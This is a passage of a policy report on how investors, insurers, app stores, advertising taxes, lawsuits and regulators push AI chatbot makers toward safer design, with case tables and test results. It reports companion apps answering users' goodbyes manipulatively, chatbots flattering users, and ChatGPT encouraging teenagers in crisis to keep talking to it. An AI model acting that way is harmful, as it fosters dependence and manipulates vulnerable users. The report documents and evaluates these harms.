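Private investors have the most influence when a company needs their money. Character.AI's investors stopped funding it, partly because of lawsuits, and OpenAI's investors questioned erotic chat while the company was still raising capital. After a company goes public, shareholders can propose resolutions, but founders often keep enough votes to defeat them. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61 per cent of the votes at Meta. In 2024 a proposal that Meta set child safety targets and report on them won less than a fifth of the votes, although its supporters calculated that most shareholders outside management had backed it. Anthropic's structure would leave its public shareholders in a similar position.

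Apple provides a better example of investors getting a design change. In January 2018, the investment firm JANA Partners and California's teachers' pension fund, which together held about $2 billion of Apple's shares, asked the company to help parents limit children's phone use. That June, Apple announced Screen Time, which tracks use and sets limits on apps. The company had said it was already planning new parental controls, so the investors may only have sped up the work. Apple makes its money from selling phones rather than from the time people spend in apps, so it could limit time on Instagram while losing little revenue. Investors in a company that earns more from longer use would be asking for a change that lowers the value of their own shares.

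### Insurers and business customers

An insurer could demand safer design as a condition of cover, as fire insurers do with sprinklers. So far, insurers have mostly moved toward refusing to cover the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion.

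If an insurance policy excludes a harm, the developer has to pay for it, which strengthens its incentive to prevent the harm unless it goes bankrupt first. Insurance that rewards safer design would solve the bankruptcy problem. In the earlier invented example, a $3 million precaution saved the companion app only $1.0 million a year in damages, partly because the company might not survive to pay them. An insurer that expected to stay in business would value the same precaution at $1.4 million and could reduce the premium by that much. The company would still lose money by taking the precaution, because an insurer pays only for claims that people bring and win. There is no well-documented case of a developer redesigning a chatbot to satisfy an insurer.

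Business customers have clearer power, since one contract can be worth thousands of subscriptions, and they have used it mainly to protect their data. In March 2023 OpenAI stopped training on material that businesses send through its programming interface, unless they agree. Companies also dislike sudden changes. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite the #keep4o campaign, it left the model available to developers who had built software on it.

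These terms do little for the public because a developer can apply them to a business product and leave its consumer app unchanged. An employer might insist on an assistant that doesn't flatter its staff, but it has no reason to care what they use at home. A company building a companion app may want one that does flatter its users.

### App stores

Apple and Google come closest to having a regulator's power. They can reject an update, remove an app or require every developer to change a default on the same day, so no company loses out by going first. In 2021 Apple made apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' services, and Meta estimated that this would reduce its 2022 revenue by about $10 billion. In November 2018 Apple removed the blogging service Tumblr's app from its store over images of child sexual abuse. Within a month Tumblr announced a ban on all adult content,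 which went much further than removing the illegal images.

The stores were more cautious with Grok. In January 2026 three American senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok while the chatbot was producing sexualised images of real people. Neither company removed either app, though both had rules against such material. Reviewers deal with developers in private, so the stores may have demanded changes, but their effect would be hard to separate from that of governments, which were also pressing xAI at the time. That same month, both stores removed some little-known "nudify" apps after a watchdog group, the Tech Transparency Project, pointed them out.

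App stores are least useful against the largest developers. A store loses almost nothing by removing a small app, but X has hundreds of millions of users, and its owner was already suing Apple for allegedly favouring ChatGPT in its store. A platform under investigation for abusing its power also has good reason to avoid banning a competitor's product.

Age ratings are a milder power. They inform parents and determine which apps a child's phone blocks when parental controls are on. Developers largely rate their own apps by answering a questionnaire. According to a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, whose son died in February 2024, Apple's store rated Character.AI 12+ until about July 2024, when the rating rose to 17+. Grok was rated 12+ in July 2025, when xAI added Ani, a flirtatious animated companion that appeared in lingerie once a user had built up enough of a relationship with it. Apple has since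 introduced ratings of 13+, 16+ and 18+. A more accurate rating keeps some children out but doesn't change how the companion behaves with everyone else.

Apple and Google also take up to 30 per cent of what people pay inside apps. A $20 monthly subscription to a companion app can therefore earn the store $6 a month, and the store also takes a share of sales of virtual outfits. Stores have no such financial interest in free chatbots. However, developers can avoid Apple's review by offering their products on the web.

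Apple already has one rule aimed at engagement, which forbids apps from sending promotional notifications unless the user has agreed to receive them. It could add a rule that companion apps must not try to keep users talking after they say goodbye. Reviewers could test for that in minutes, and the rule would apply to Replika, Talkie and PolyBuzz at once.

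## Can taxes, subsidies and public purchasing make beneficial design pay?

A rule against flattery has to define flattery, whereas a tax or subsidy can change how much each design earns and leave the design itself to the developer. Economists predict how companies will respond with a theory called directed technical change, which Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did much to develop. Companies put their research where they expect the most profit, so a policy that shifts profits can also shift what they invent.

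Acemoglu explained in *Directed Technical Change* (2002) that companies have two main incentives to develop a technology, a high price for its products and a large market for the technology. The strength of each incentive depends on how easily people can substitute one thing for another.

In a simplified version, a research project succeeds with probability s, and success earns m dollars a year from each of N users. If two projects cost the same, a company will work on benefit (B) rather than engagement (E) when:

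s_B·m_B·N_B > s_E·m_E·N_E

| Invented figures | Keep free users chatting longer | Help subscribers reach their goals sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 50% | 40% |
| Extra income per user | $1 in advertising | $20 in fees |
| Users | 100 million | 5 million |
| Expected return | $50 million | $40 million |

This company chooses the engagement project. A 10 per cent tax on advertising revenue would cut that project's return to $45 million, which isn't enough to change the decision. The company would switch if the tax exceeded 20 per cent or if a subsidy for the other project exceeded $10 million.

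The company's choice of project also affects its later choices. If it learns enough from the second project to raise its chance of success to 55 per cent, a similar project will be worth $55 million, and the company will choose it without any tax. Economists call this path dependence. It is a reason to start with a strong policy, which the government may later be able to drop.

### Fuel prices and car patents

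The best-known test of the theory comes from the car industry. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues compared "clean" patents, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, with "dirty" ones, for internal combustion engines. They counted only inventions valuable enough for a company to patent in all three of Europe, Japan and the United States.

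Fuel prices differ between countries mainly because of tax, and car makers sell in different places, so the researchers calculated a fuel price for each company, weighted by its exposure to each market. A rise in Japanese fuel tax affects Toyota more than General Motors, so comparing the two helps separate the effect of fuel prices from changes affecting the whole industry.

Companies facing higher fuel prices produced more clean patents and fewer dirty ones. They also tended to keep patenting whichever kind they had patented before. *Green Innovation* (Hémous, 2024), a lecture by one of the researchers, gives an elasticity of about −0.8 for purely dirty patents, so a 10 per cent rise in fuel prices is associated with about 7 per cent fewer of them. The number of patents for making petrol engines more efficient barely changed. Expensive fuel makes an efficient engine more valuable but also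 shrinks the market for petrol cars.

Public attitudes, like taxes, can redirect research. In a separate study of 8,562 companies, Aghion and co-workers found that car makers exposed to greener public attitudes were more likely to patent clean technology, especially where competition was strong. That is encouraging for campaigners, but competition may reward the wrong design in chatbots, because people often can't tell that a chatbot is flattering them, whereas car buyers know whether a car is electric.

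Path dependence may also be weaker for chatbots. In *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation*, Donald (2025) argues that clean technologies can catch up without a huge policy push if they can build on knowledge from dirty ones. Much of what engineers learn by building an engaging chatbot, such as how to give it a memory or a natural voice, would be just as useful for building a more beneficial one.

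### How a levy took sugar out of soft drinks

In March 2016 the British government announced a levy on soft drinks, to begin in April 2018. Manufacturers and importers would pay 24 pence a litre on drinks with more than 8 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, 18 pence on those with 5 to 8 grams, and nothing on those with less. Two years' notice gave them time to change their recipes.

In *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2020), Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues used supermarket websites to track which drinks were on sale. Before the levy was announced, 51.7 per cent of drinks in the categories it covered had enough sugar to incur it. By February 2019 only 15.4 per cent did, 33.8 percentage points lower than if the earlier trend had continued. More than half of that fall came before any company had paid the levy.

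Exempt drinks, such as fruit juice and flavoured milk, fell 7.9 points below their own trend. If a wider movement against sugar explains that, the levy's effect may be closer to 26 points. Before the levy, Tesco and Asda had also announced plans to cut sugar, and *Labelling changes in response to a tax on sugar-sweetened beverages* concludes that the levy sped up a process already under way. Even so, an Austrian campaign for voluntary cuts raised the number of drinks below its sugar target by only 13 per cent in seven years.

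*The impact of the UK soft drink industry levy* reports that the share of drinks below the threshold was still rising slowly in March 2020. But many manufacturers cut sugar to just under 5 grams, doing little more than the levy rewarded.

### What could play the part of sugar?

Officials could measure fuel and sugar, both were closely tied to the harm, and companies had substitutes that customers would accept. Chatbots rarely meet all three conditions. Minutes of use and messages sent are easy to count but are a poor guide to harm, and flattery, which is more closely tied to it, is harder to measure.

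The nearest equivalent to sugar is probably a companion app's manipulation of users who try to say goodbye. Suppose a government charged developers $1 a year per user if their app responded manipulatively to more than 5 per cent of test farewells, and $3 if it did so for more than 25 per cent. Developers could avoid the charge by designing their apps to let users leave. Based on De Freitas and colleagues' 2025 audit, the developers of PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika and Character.AI would have paid the higher rate, Chai's developer the lower rate and Flourish's nothing.

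A ban would be simpler in this case, because nobody needs a chatbot that pleads with them to stay. A levy makes more sense for something people want in moderation, such as warmth, but any particular threshold would be hard to justify. Developers would also train their chatbots to pass the test, just as drinks manufacturers aimed for 4.9 grams of sugar to stay under the threshold for the sugar levy.

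### Taxing digital advertising

A government can tax advertising without having to assess individual conversations. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising*, propose a 50 per cent tax on a company's digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year. They would leave subscriptions untaxed, because they want to push companies away from advertising, not raise money. They also expect the tax to shift AI research away from ways of holding people's attention.

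Paul Romer, another economist, had already proposed a tax on digital advertising revenue above $5 billion, at rates that rise with revenue. Brookings' *What is a digital ad tax?* calculates that a company with $60 billion in advertising revenue would owe about $22 billion, while two companies half that size would owe $5 billion each. Romer wants the tax to encourage the largest companies to split up. On advertising revenue of $3 billion a year, its December 2026 rate, OpenAI would owe nothing under Romer's plan and up to $1.25 billion under Acemoglu and Johnson's.

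The earlier invented example of a free ChatGPT user shows why the rate matters. Another 100 messages from that user brought in $2.00 in advertising revenue and raised profit by $1.10.

| Tax on advertising revenue | Profit from 100 more messages | The same, if computing costs fall to a seventh |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.10 | $1.96 |
| 10% | $0.90 | $1.76 |
| 50% | $0.10 | $0.96 |

A 10 per cent tax mainly raises money. A 50 per cent tax removes almost all of the incentive to prolong the conversation, but most of that incentive returns when computing gets cheaper.

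American states have chosen the lower rates. Maryland introduced the first such tax in 2021, at 2.5 to 10 per cent, and collected about $93 million for 2022. On 14 August 2026 the Maryland Tax Court struck it down and ordered refunds. According to *Ad Infinitum* (Megally, Wingfield and Enriquez, 2026), a briefing from a law firm that advises companies on such taxes, the state had taxed online advertising but not similar advertising in print or on billboards, a difference that the federal Internet Tax Freedom Act forbids. The court also objected to basing a company's rate on its worldwide revenue. Maryland appealed in September, according to MediaPost's *Maryland Seeks To Reinstate Digital Ad Tax* (2026).

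Illinois and Utah plan to start taxing targeted advertising on 1 January 2027, Illinois at 10 per cent and Utah at 4.7 per cent. Illinois will also charge social media platforms 10 to 50 cents a month for each user, according to MultiState (2026), which tracks state legislation. That fee is the same whether a user spends five minutes or five hours on the platform, so it gives the platform no reason to change its design. NetChoice, a technology industry group, has sued over both Illinois taxes.

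States could get around the federal law by taxing all advertising equally, as Nick Johnson (2026) proposes in *Taxing Advertising Would Modernize State Sales Tax Bases for the Information Age*. Congress could also pass a national tax, since the law restricts only state and local governments. Both taxes would be unpopular with advertisers. Brookings warns that platforms such as Meta may raise their prices to pass the tax on to advertisers, including small businesses such as local restaurants.

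Companies may also shift their profits or relabel their revenue. Acemoglu and Johnson propose taxing revenue because multinationals can too easily move profits to tax havens. Relabelling is harder to prevent. If Meta's agent, Muse, takes a commission when someone buys a television, the company may not count the commission as advertising revenue, although it creates much the same conflict of interest.

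A tax also affects advertising that pays for useful services, such as ChatGPT's free plan, which OpenAI might cut back if the tax were heavy. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that a company could still offer some material free and without ads alongside a paid service, as the newsletter platform Substack does. This only partly solves the problem, because generating a chatbot reply costs more than sending a newsletter to one more reader, which costs almost nothing.

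The biggest gap in their argument is the assumption that subscriptions reward quality. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated a flattering chatbot's answers as better, so they might well pay for such a chatbot. An advertising tax would weaken developers' motive to prolong conversations but not their motive to win users' approval.

### Steering AI toward workers, and toward well-being

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) apply the theory to jobs in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They imagine three AI tools for aircraft maintenance, including one that directs an untrained person step by step and another that helps a trained mechanic diagnose faults and practise on realistic cases. Both can keep aircraft flying, but only the second makes the mechanic's expertise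 more valuable.

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the market produces too few tools like the mechanic's assistant. Workers who are hard to replace can demand higher pay, so managers may prefer a tool that makes workers easier to replace, even if it lowers total output. Developers then build what managers will buy. Their proposals include research grants, stricter competition law and a tax code that no longer favours software over staff.

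Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) derive an ideal tax on technology in *Steering Technological Progress*. Output is F(ℓ; A), where ℓ is the labour and capital that people supply and A describes the technology. Without a tax, a company adjusts A until no further change would increase output (F_A = 0). With a tax of τ, it stops where F_A = τ, which sacrifices some output. The government sets τ according to who gains, and subsidises technology that raises the earnings of people for whom an extra dollar matters most.

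In the latest version of their paper, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find that steering is most useful where the social safety net works badly. As AI makes labour less valuable, steering at first becomes more worthwhile, but past a certain point it is better to redistribute income directly and to focus steering more on human well-being than on productivity. If they are right, the design of AI companions and advisers will matter more to economic policy as AI takes over more work.

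### Public purchasing, prizes and public models

A government can also create a market for better design by being a large customer. Acemoglu and colleagues recommend starting with health care and education, because public insurance pays for 43 per cent of American health spending and public money covers 92 per cent of school spending. Public insurers could, for example, pay for care from nurse practitioners who use AI tools.

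A 2009 law used payments and penalties to get hospitals to adopt electronic health records. About 10 per cent of hospitals had them beforehand, and nearly all did within a decade. The law shows that public money can spread a technology quickly, but not that it improves the design, because many doctors found the records clumsy and time-consuming.

Energy Star is a better precedent for design. In 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that met this standard by switching to a low-power mode when idle. Within a few years most new computers did so, including those sold to private customers. Manufacturers had little reason to build a separate, wasteful version. A chatbot company can maintain two versions much more cheaply, so a school's contract might not change the app that pupils use at home.

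Acemoglu and colleagues also propose prizes, modelled on those of the American defence research agency DARPA. The government sets a goal and rewards whoever reaches it, instead of specifying the product in advance. A prize needs a way to score the entries, and *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) argues that benchmarks of an AI system's value to people could themselves shift developers' incentives. Any such score would have the same measurement and gaming problems as other targets for benefit.

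Governments can also fund a model themselves. In September 2025, Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model. A public developer doesn't have to please advertisers, but its model could still learn to flatter users from their ratings, and it can help only people who choose to use it. Public funding is also comparatively small. The American government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, while OpenAI alone reportedly expected to burn $45 billion in 2026. Acemoglu and colleagues think $3 billion is enough to make a difference. That is plausible for neglected questions, such as how an AI tool can help people learn instead of doing the work for them.

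### Can officials tell which designs are beneficial?

The economist Joshua Gans doubts that anyone can identify pro-worker AI in advance. In *wtf is pro worker ai*, he considers an example from Acemoglu and colleagues, an AI assistant for teachers. The assistant might make skilled teachers more valuable, or it might push down their pay by letting less skilled people do their job. Gans would first identify a cost that the market leaves out, as economists did with pollution, and only then look for a policy.

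Acemoglu and colleagues reply that governments should set goals rather than dictate how AI is used, and let companies compete to meet them. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson similarly prefers broad tax incentives to rules about specific technologies, because incentives let the market find the best approach. This reduces the risk of governments backing a bad product, but they still have to choose the goal.

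Flattery meets Gans's test better than most examples in the pro-worker debate, because some of the harm falls on people outside the conversation, such as the sister in the earlier example of a quarrel. But nobody knows how large that harm is, so a government couldn't say how heavily to tax flattery. A school choosing between two AI tutors has an easier task, because it only needs to find out which one flatters pupils less.

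## Did pressure cause the changes, and do they hold when tested?

Britain's soft drinks levy exempted some drinks, so researchers could see how much sugar manufacturers were removing anyway. AI companies rarely provide such a comparison. When one changes its chatbot after a lawsuit or bad press, it might have made the same change without any pressure.

A company may change its product for reasons other than pressure. The change may save money, as limits on messages did in 2026, when several companies were struggling with computing costs. It may help the company compete, as Anthropic's refusal of advertising does. Or the company may have already planned it, as Apple said of the parental controls its investors requested in 2018.

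A company may also change a product to try to prevent a new law. Meta introduced Teen Accounts, a version of Instagram with extra protections, in September 2024, shortly before a House of Representatives hearing on the Kids Online Safety Act. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), a report from a children's advocacy group that supports the bill, calls the timing "almost certainly not coincidental". An expected law is still outside pressure, but campaigners would be wrong to credit such a change to bad publicity alone.

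### Evidence that pressure was the cause

Timing is the easiest evidence to find that pressure caused a change, but it can mislead. On the day Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, the company announced a version of its model that was less likely to give minors sensitive material. It had almost certainly started that work before she sued. The company may have been preparing for a lawsuit since her son's death eight months earlier, or it may have wanted the change anyway. Timing is more convincing when several companies act just before a deadline that none of them chose, as they did before Britain began enforcing its children's code.

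A change made only in the country where a regulator acted is better evidence that pressure caused it. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, after a breach exposed conversations and payment details. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it after fixing several of the violations. OpenAI kept the service running in other countries, so the order is the obvious explanation. The effect of the same authority's order against Replika is harder to judge, because the company removed erotic role-play everywhere. The order may still have been the cause, since one version of an app is cheaper to run than two, but the company could have had other motives.

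Internal documents can reveal why a company changed a product. Frances Haugen's disclosures, for example, showed that Facebook changed its feed in 2018 partly to revive commenting. But these documents usually come out through leaks and lawsuits, so outsiders know most about companies that were already in trouble.

The remaining method is to compare a company under pressure with one that isn't. Between May 2024 and September 2026, the violation rate of OpenAI's models roughly halved on EUDAIMONIA, the test of whether chatbots foster dependence. Families were suing OpenAI for much of that time, but their lawsuits may not explain the improvement. xAI's models improved more, although the families who sued over suicides and delusions had targeted OpenAI and Character.AI rather than xAI.

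The lawsuits may still have had an effect. Governments were investigating xAI over sexualised images, and xAI could also have taken precautions after seeing its rivals sued. If it did, the comparison understates the lawsuits' effect.

### What companies do after an incident

Systematic studies of how AI companies respond mostly rely on databases of news reports. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify what followed 1,060 incidents. Those responsible made a public statement in 51 per cent of cases. The system's design changed in 10.6 per cent, and a product or feature was withdrawn permanently or for a long time in 4.4 per cent.

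Popchanovska and colleagues took one article for each of 9,705 entries in three databases and classified the responses in 6,893 of them. Depending on the database, 19.5 to 25.2 per cent of these mentioned a restriction on the product or its use, 33.5 to 44.6 per cent mentioned legal or regulatory action, and 3.3 to 4.4 per cent mentioned public denial or avoidance.

These proportions probably make companies look more responsive than they are. They leave out 2,803 entries where the model found no reported response or no AI incident, and a company's silence rarely leads to an article. They also count announcements that nobody has checked. The paper gives ChatGPT's 2025 break reminder as an example of a restriction, but Joshi and colleagues classed that pop-up as a dark pattern.

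Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, looked for companies' own accounts of what had gone wrong. Of 962 incidents in one database, 48 had a report that editors had labelled as a response. The researchers read these reports and found that 97 per cent were not official company responses. Many instead recorded the reactions of victims, parents or legislators.

The same organisation built and ran the system, as with ChatGPT and most companion apps, in 45 per cent of all the incidents but only 33 per cent of those with a labelled response. That is about 16 incidents instead of the expected 22, which is only slight evidence that such companies are less forthcoming.

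None of these three studies compares companies that faced pressure with similar ones that didn't, so they don't establish what caused the companies' responses. Counting news reports can also make a successful intervention look like a failure. In October 2023, California suspended the permits of Cruise, a driverless taxi company, and official records showed its collisions falling almost to zero. But *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) shows that risk, as measured from a database of news reports, rose by 0.37 standard deviations because the suspension itself attracted coverage, though the rise wasn't statistically significant.

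### Testing ChatGPT for Teens

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, families and Florida were already suing the company. The product is a collection of settings, instructions and filters for teenagers' accounts, rather than a separate model. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August, then repeated the tests after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts in all. Its October report, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), rated the chatbot an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s and urged OpenAI to keep them off it.

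Psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a referral to a source of help. The table shows how ChatGPT responded to those prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| Share of responses to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
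| Offered any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The fall from 77 to 74 per cent is only about six prompts and could be chance. The fall in hotline referrals, from 63 to 3 per cent on depression and from 88 to 77 per cent on suicide and self-harm, is harder to dismiss. But the institute's clinicians judged much of the advice sound, and in some areas better than before the launch.

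Follow-up questions can keep people talking. The share of responses to these prompts that contained a question fell from nearly all before the launch to 13 per cent afterwards. A developer that only counted questions would have recorded an improvement, even though many of the missing questions had checked whether the teenager was safe and ChatGPT still invited people to stay. For example, it told a tester who had described signs of psychosis, "You can keep talking with me about what you're noticing."

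OpenAI had also promised that ChatGPT would not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it had feelings. The institute tested 168 prompts about relationships and growing up, and most of the replies were much the same as before the launch. When a tester said that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, both the earlier and later replies included "You don't have to stop talking to me." ChatGPT refused explicit requests for romantic or sexual role-play, as it had before the launch.

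In nearly 2,000 prompts, testers saw ChatGPT's break reminder twice, each time in a conversation of more than 150 messages. It never appeared in three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts spread over several conversations. The reminder seems to depend on the length of a single conversation, so a teenager who keeps starting new ones may never see it.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI disputed the findings, and Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, reported its objections in most detail.

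| Feature | What testers found | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Parental alerts | None on more than a dozen new accounts, after up to an hour of explicit talk about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating | Much of the testing came before the parent and teenager's accounts had finished linking |
| Age prediction | Accounts registered to 19-year-olds never switched to teen mode in seven days, though testers said they were 13 | A prediction can take two weeks, with some added protection meanwhile |
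| Study Hours, when ChatGPT should tutor instead of giving answers | Teenagers can escape by deleting "@study" from a message | This flexibility is deliberate |
| Crisis referrals | ChatGPT missed more than one in four | Larger-scale data show more hotline information reaching under-18s |

The objection about alerts is partly valid. OpenAI told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but it added this to its help page only after seeing the draft. The institute says that some of its accounts had been linked for longer and others hadn't, but doesn't say how many. On an older account, testers sent 251 prompts that warranted help and received two alerts, both within an hour of starting on the topic. The tests show that alerts can work, but not how reliably.

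The age prediction test showed that a 13-year-old who claims to be 19 can use ChatGPT for at least a week without the full protections, but it was too short to show that the system fails on OpenAI's timetable. The two sides agree on what happens with Study Hours, but not on what parents were entitled to expect.

Both hotline figures may be right, because real teenagers raise different subjects than the testers did. Outsiders would need OpenAI's data to check this.

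The institute acknowledges a weakness in the before-and-after comparison: OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. The institute also didn't measure how consistently its reviewers scored responses. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it reviews. Common Sense Media wasn't lenient, even though that funding would give it a reason to be.

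In 2025 Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT "high risk" in general and "unacceptable" for mental health support. The new assessment combined the two, so its harsh rating doesn't mean that ChatGPT had become more dangerous overall. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), an earlier review of several chatbots, had already found them better at handling explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm.

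Some of the missing protection is clearly feasible. The institute had tested mental health apps for teenagers that phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure. OpenAI's Quiet Hours also shut the app down on schedule, as parents would expect, unless the teenager changed the device's time zone.

### Instagram's safety tools

Meta had made similar promises about Instagram. For the Fairplay report, former Meta employee Arturo Béjar and researchers at Cybersecurity for Democracy, a university research group, tested 47 of the 53 safety features on Meta's public list. Between March and July 2025, they set up accounts for invented teenagers, parents, and adults who wanted to contact teenagers, and tried each feature in a realistic situation.

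They rated 30 features, or 64 per cent, as ineffective or no longer available. Another nine reduced harm but had notable limitations, and eight worked as advertised. Instagram's time-management tools were among those that failed.

Meta said the report misrepresented its efforts on teenagers' safety, according to The Independent. Its head of safety, Antigone Davis, told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ that the company disagreed with the methodology. The headline figure is blunt because it counts minor and major tools equally and groups tools that failed with tools that Meta had withdrawn and might have replaced. Meta could answer the criticism by publishing how well each tool works, which it can measure better than outsiders can.

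### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the eight commitments, using evidence the company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed last, scored lowest, at 13 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

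These scores measure what companies disclose, not how their products behave. A company could protect its model weights perfectly and still score zero because it kept the details secret. The commitments also covered little of this report's subject. They included protecting children, but not reducing flattery or compulsive use.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a commitment had changed anything, since a company can promise what it already does. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, what they did and whether they would have done it without the commitment. Outsiders would still need to verify the answer, but they would have a specific claim to investigate.

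### Do the changes last?

A test shows only how a product works on the day of the test. Meta's list of safety features still included "Take a Break", which it had discontinued. Xiao and colleagues found that when a company withdraws a feature after an incident, it is often unclear whether the feature stays withdrawn, and that similar features sometimes reappear.

Replika restored erotic role-play for its existing customers, and OpenAI promised a friendlier ChatGPT two months after making it less validating. In both cases, customers who missed the old version were still complaining after the original pressure had eased.

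Legal commitments, such as TikTok's binding promise to the European Commission, are harder to abandon than voluntary ones. A weaker measure that a court can enforce may therefore do more good over time than a stronger one that the company can drop at will.

### Where do the users go?

Pressure can also move harm elsewhere. Companies have reserved their strictest protections for minors, so a teenager who registers as an adult may not receive them. Other teenagers may switch to an app with weaker protections.

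In the 2025 audit by De Freitas and colleagues, Character.AI's chatbots responded manipulatively to 26.5 per cent of goodbyes, and PolyBuzz's to 59 per cent. Suppose that some of the teenagers whom Character.AI excluded moved to PolyBuzz and used it just as much, while the rest gave up companion apps. The ban would then reduce the number of manipulative responses to goodbyes only if fewer than 45 per cent of the excluded teenagers moved. This calculation covers only one kind of harm and does not estimate how many teenagers moved.

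The small fall in ChatGPT's daily users during the QuitGPT boycott suggests that most users of general chatbots don't leave. But those users were free to stay, whereas a teenager shut out of an app has to find an alternative, lie about their age or do without.

In a survey by the Youth AI Safety Institute, 40 per cent of 9- to 17-year-olds mentioned using ChatGPT, far more than named any other chatbot. If OpenAI excluded this age group, as the institute asks, the result would depend heavily on which products they used instead.

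### The main cases compared

For each change, the table shows the highest of four levels that the evidence supports: announced, shipped, confirmed by outside tests, or shown to affect users as intended. It includes two campaigns that did not change the engagement or advertising model, because listing only successes would make pressure look more effective than it is. The ratings in the last column are judgments based on timing, geography, documents and comparisons.

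| Pressure | Change | Highest level | Evidence that pressure caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad publicity for Facebook after 2016 | Feed favours "meaningful social interactions" | Shipped | Moderate: staff also feared falling activity |
| Advertising boycott of Facebook, 2020 | New rules on posts and ads, not on engagement | Shipped | Moderate: employees and auditors also pressed for change |
| UK children's code, 2021 | YouTube autoplay off by default and fewer late TikTok notifications for teenagers | Shipped | Strong: several companies acted just before enforcement |
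| EU case against TikTok Lite, 2024 | Rewards scheme withdrawn from the EU | Shipped | Strong: TikTok suspended it two days after a formal threat |
| New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta | Time limits and fewer notifications for teenagers | Announced | Mixed: the court made them binding, but Meta had proposed many |
| Italian order against Replika, 2023 | Erotic role-play removed, then partly restored | Shipped | Moderate: close timing, but the change went beyond the order |
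| Complaints about flattery, April 2025 | GPT-4o update withdrawn | Shipped | Strong: OpenAI acted within days |
| Complaints and reports of users in crisis, 2025 | GPT-5 validates users less and handles crises better | Confirmed by outside tests | Weak: a new model was likely anyway |
| #keep4o campaign, August 2025 | GPT-4o restored for paying customers | Shipped | Strong: OpenAI reversed its decision within days |
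| Lawsuits, regulators and press reports about Character.AI | Open-ended chat ended for under-18s | Shipped | Strong for the combination, weak for any one of them |
| Lawsuits over teenagers' use of ChatGPT | Parental controls, age prediction and teen mode | Partly confirmed by outside tests | Moderate: the Raines had asked for some of this, but laws were also coming |
| Government action over Grok, January 2026 | Limits on sexualised images of real people | Shipped, but failed outside tests | Strong: xAI tightened its limits as investigations opened |
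| Objections from staff, advisers and investors | OpenAI's erotic chat put on hold | Announced plan never shipped | Moderate: technical problems and other priorities also mattered |
| Users leaving ChatGPT over advertising, 2026 | None: OpenAI kept its ads | None | No change to explain |
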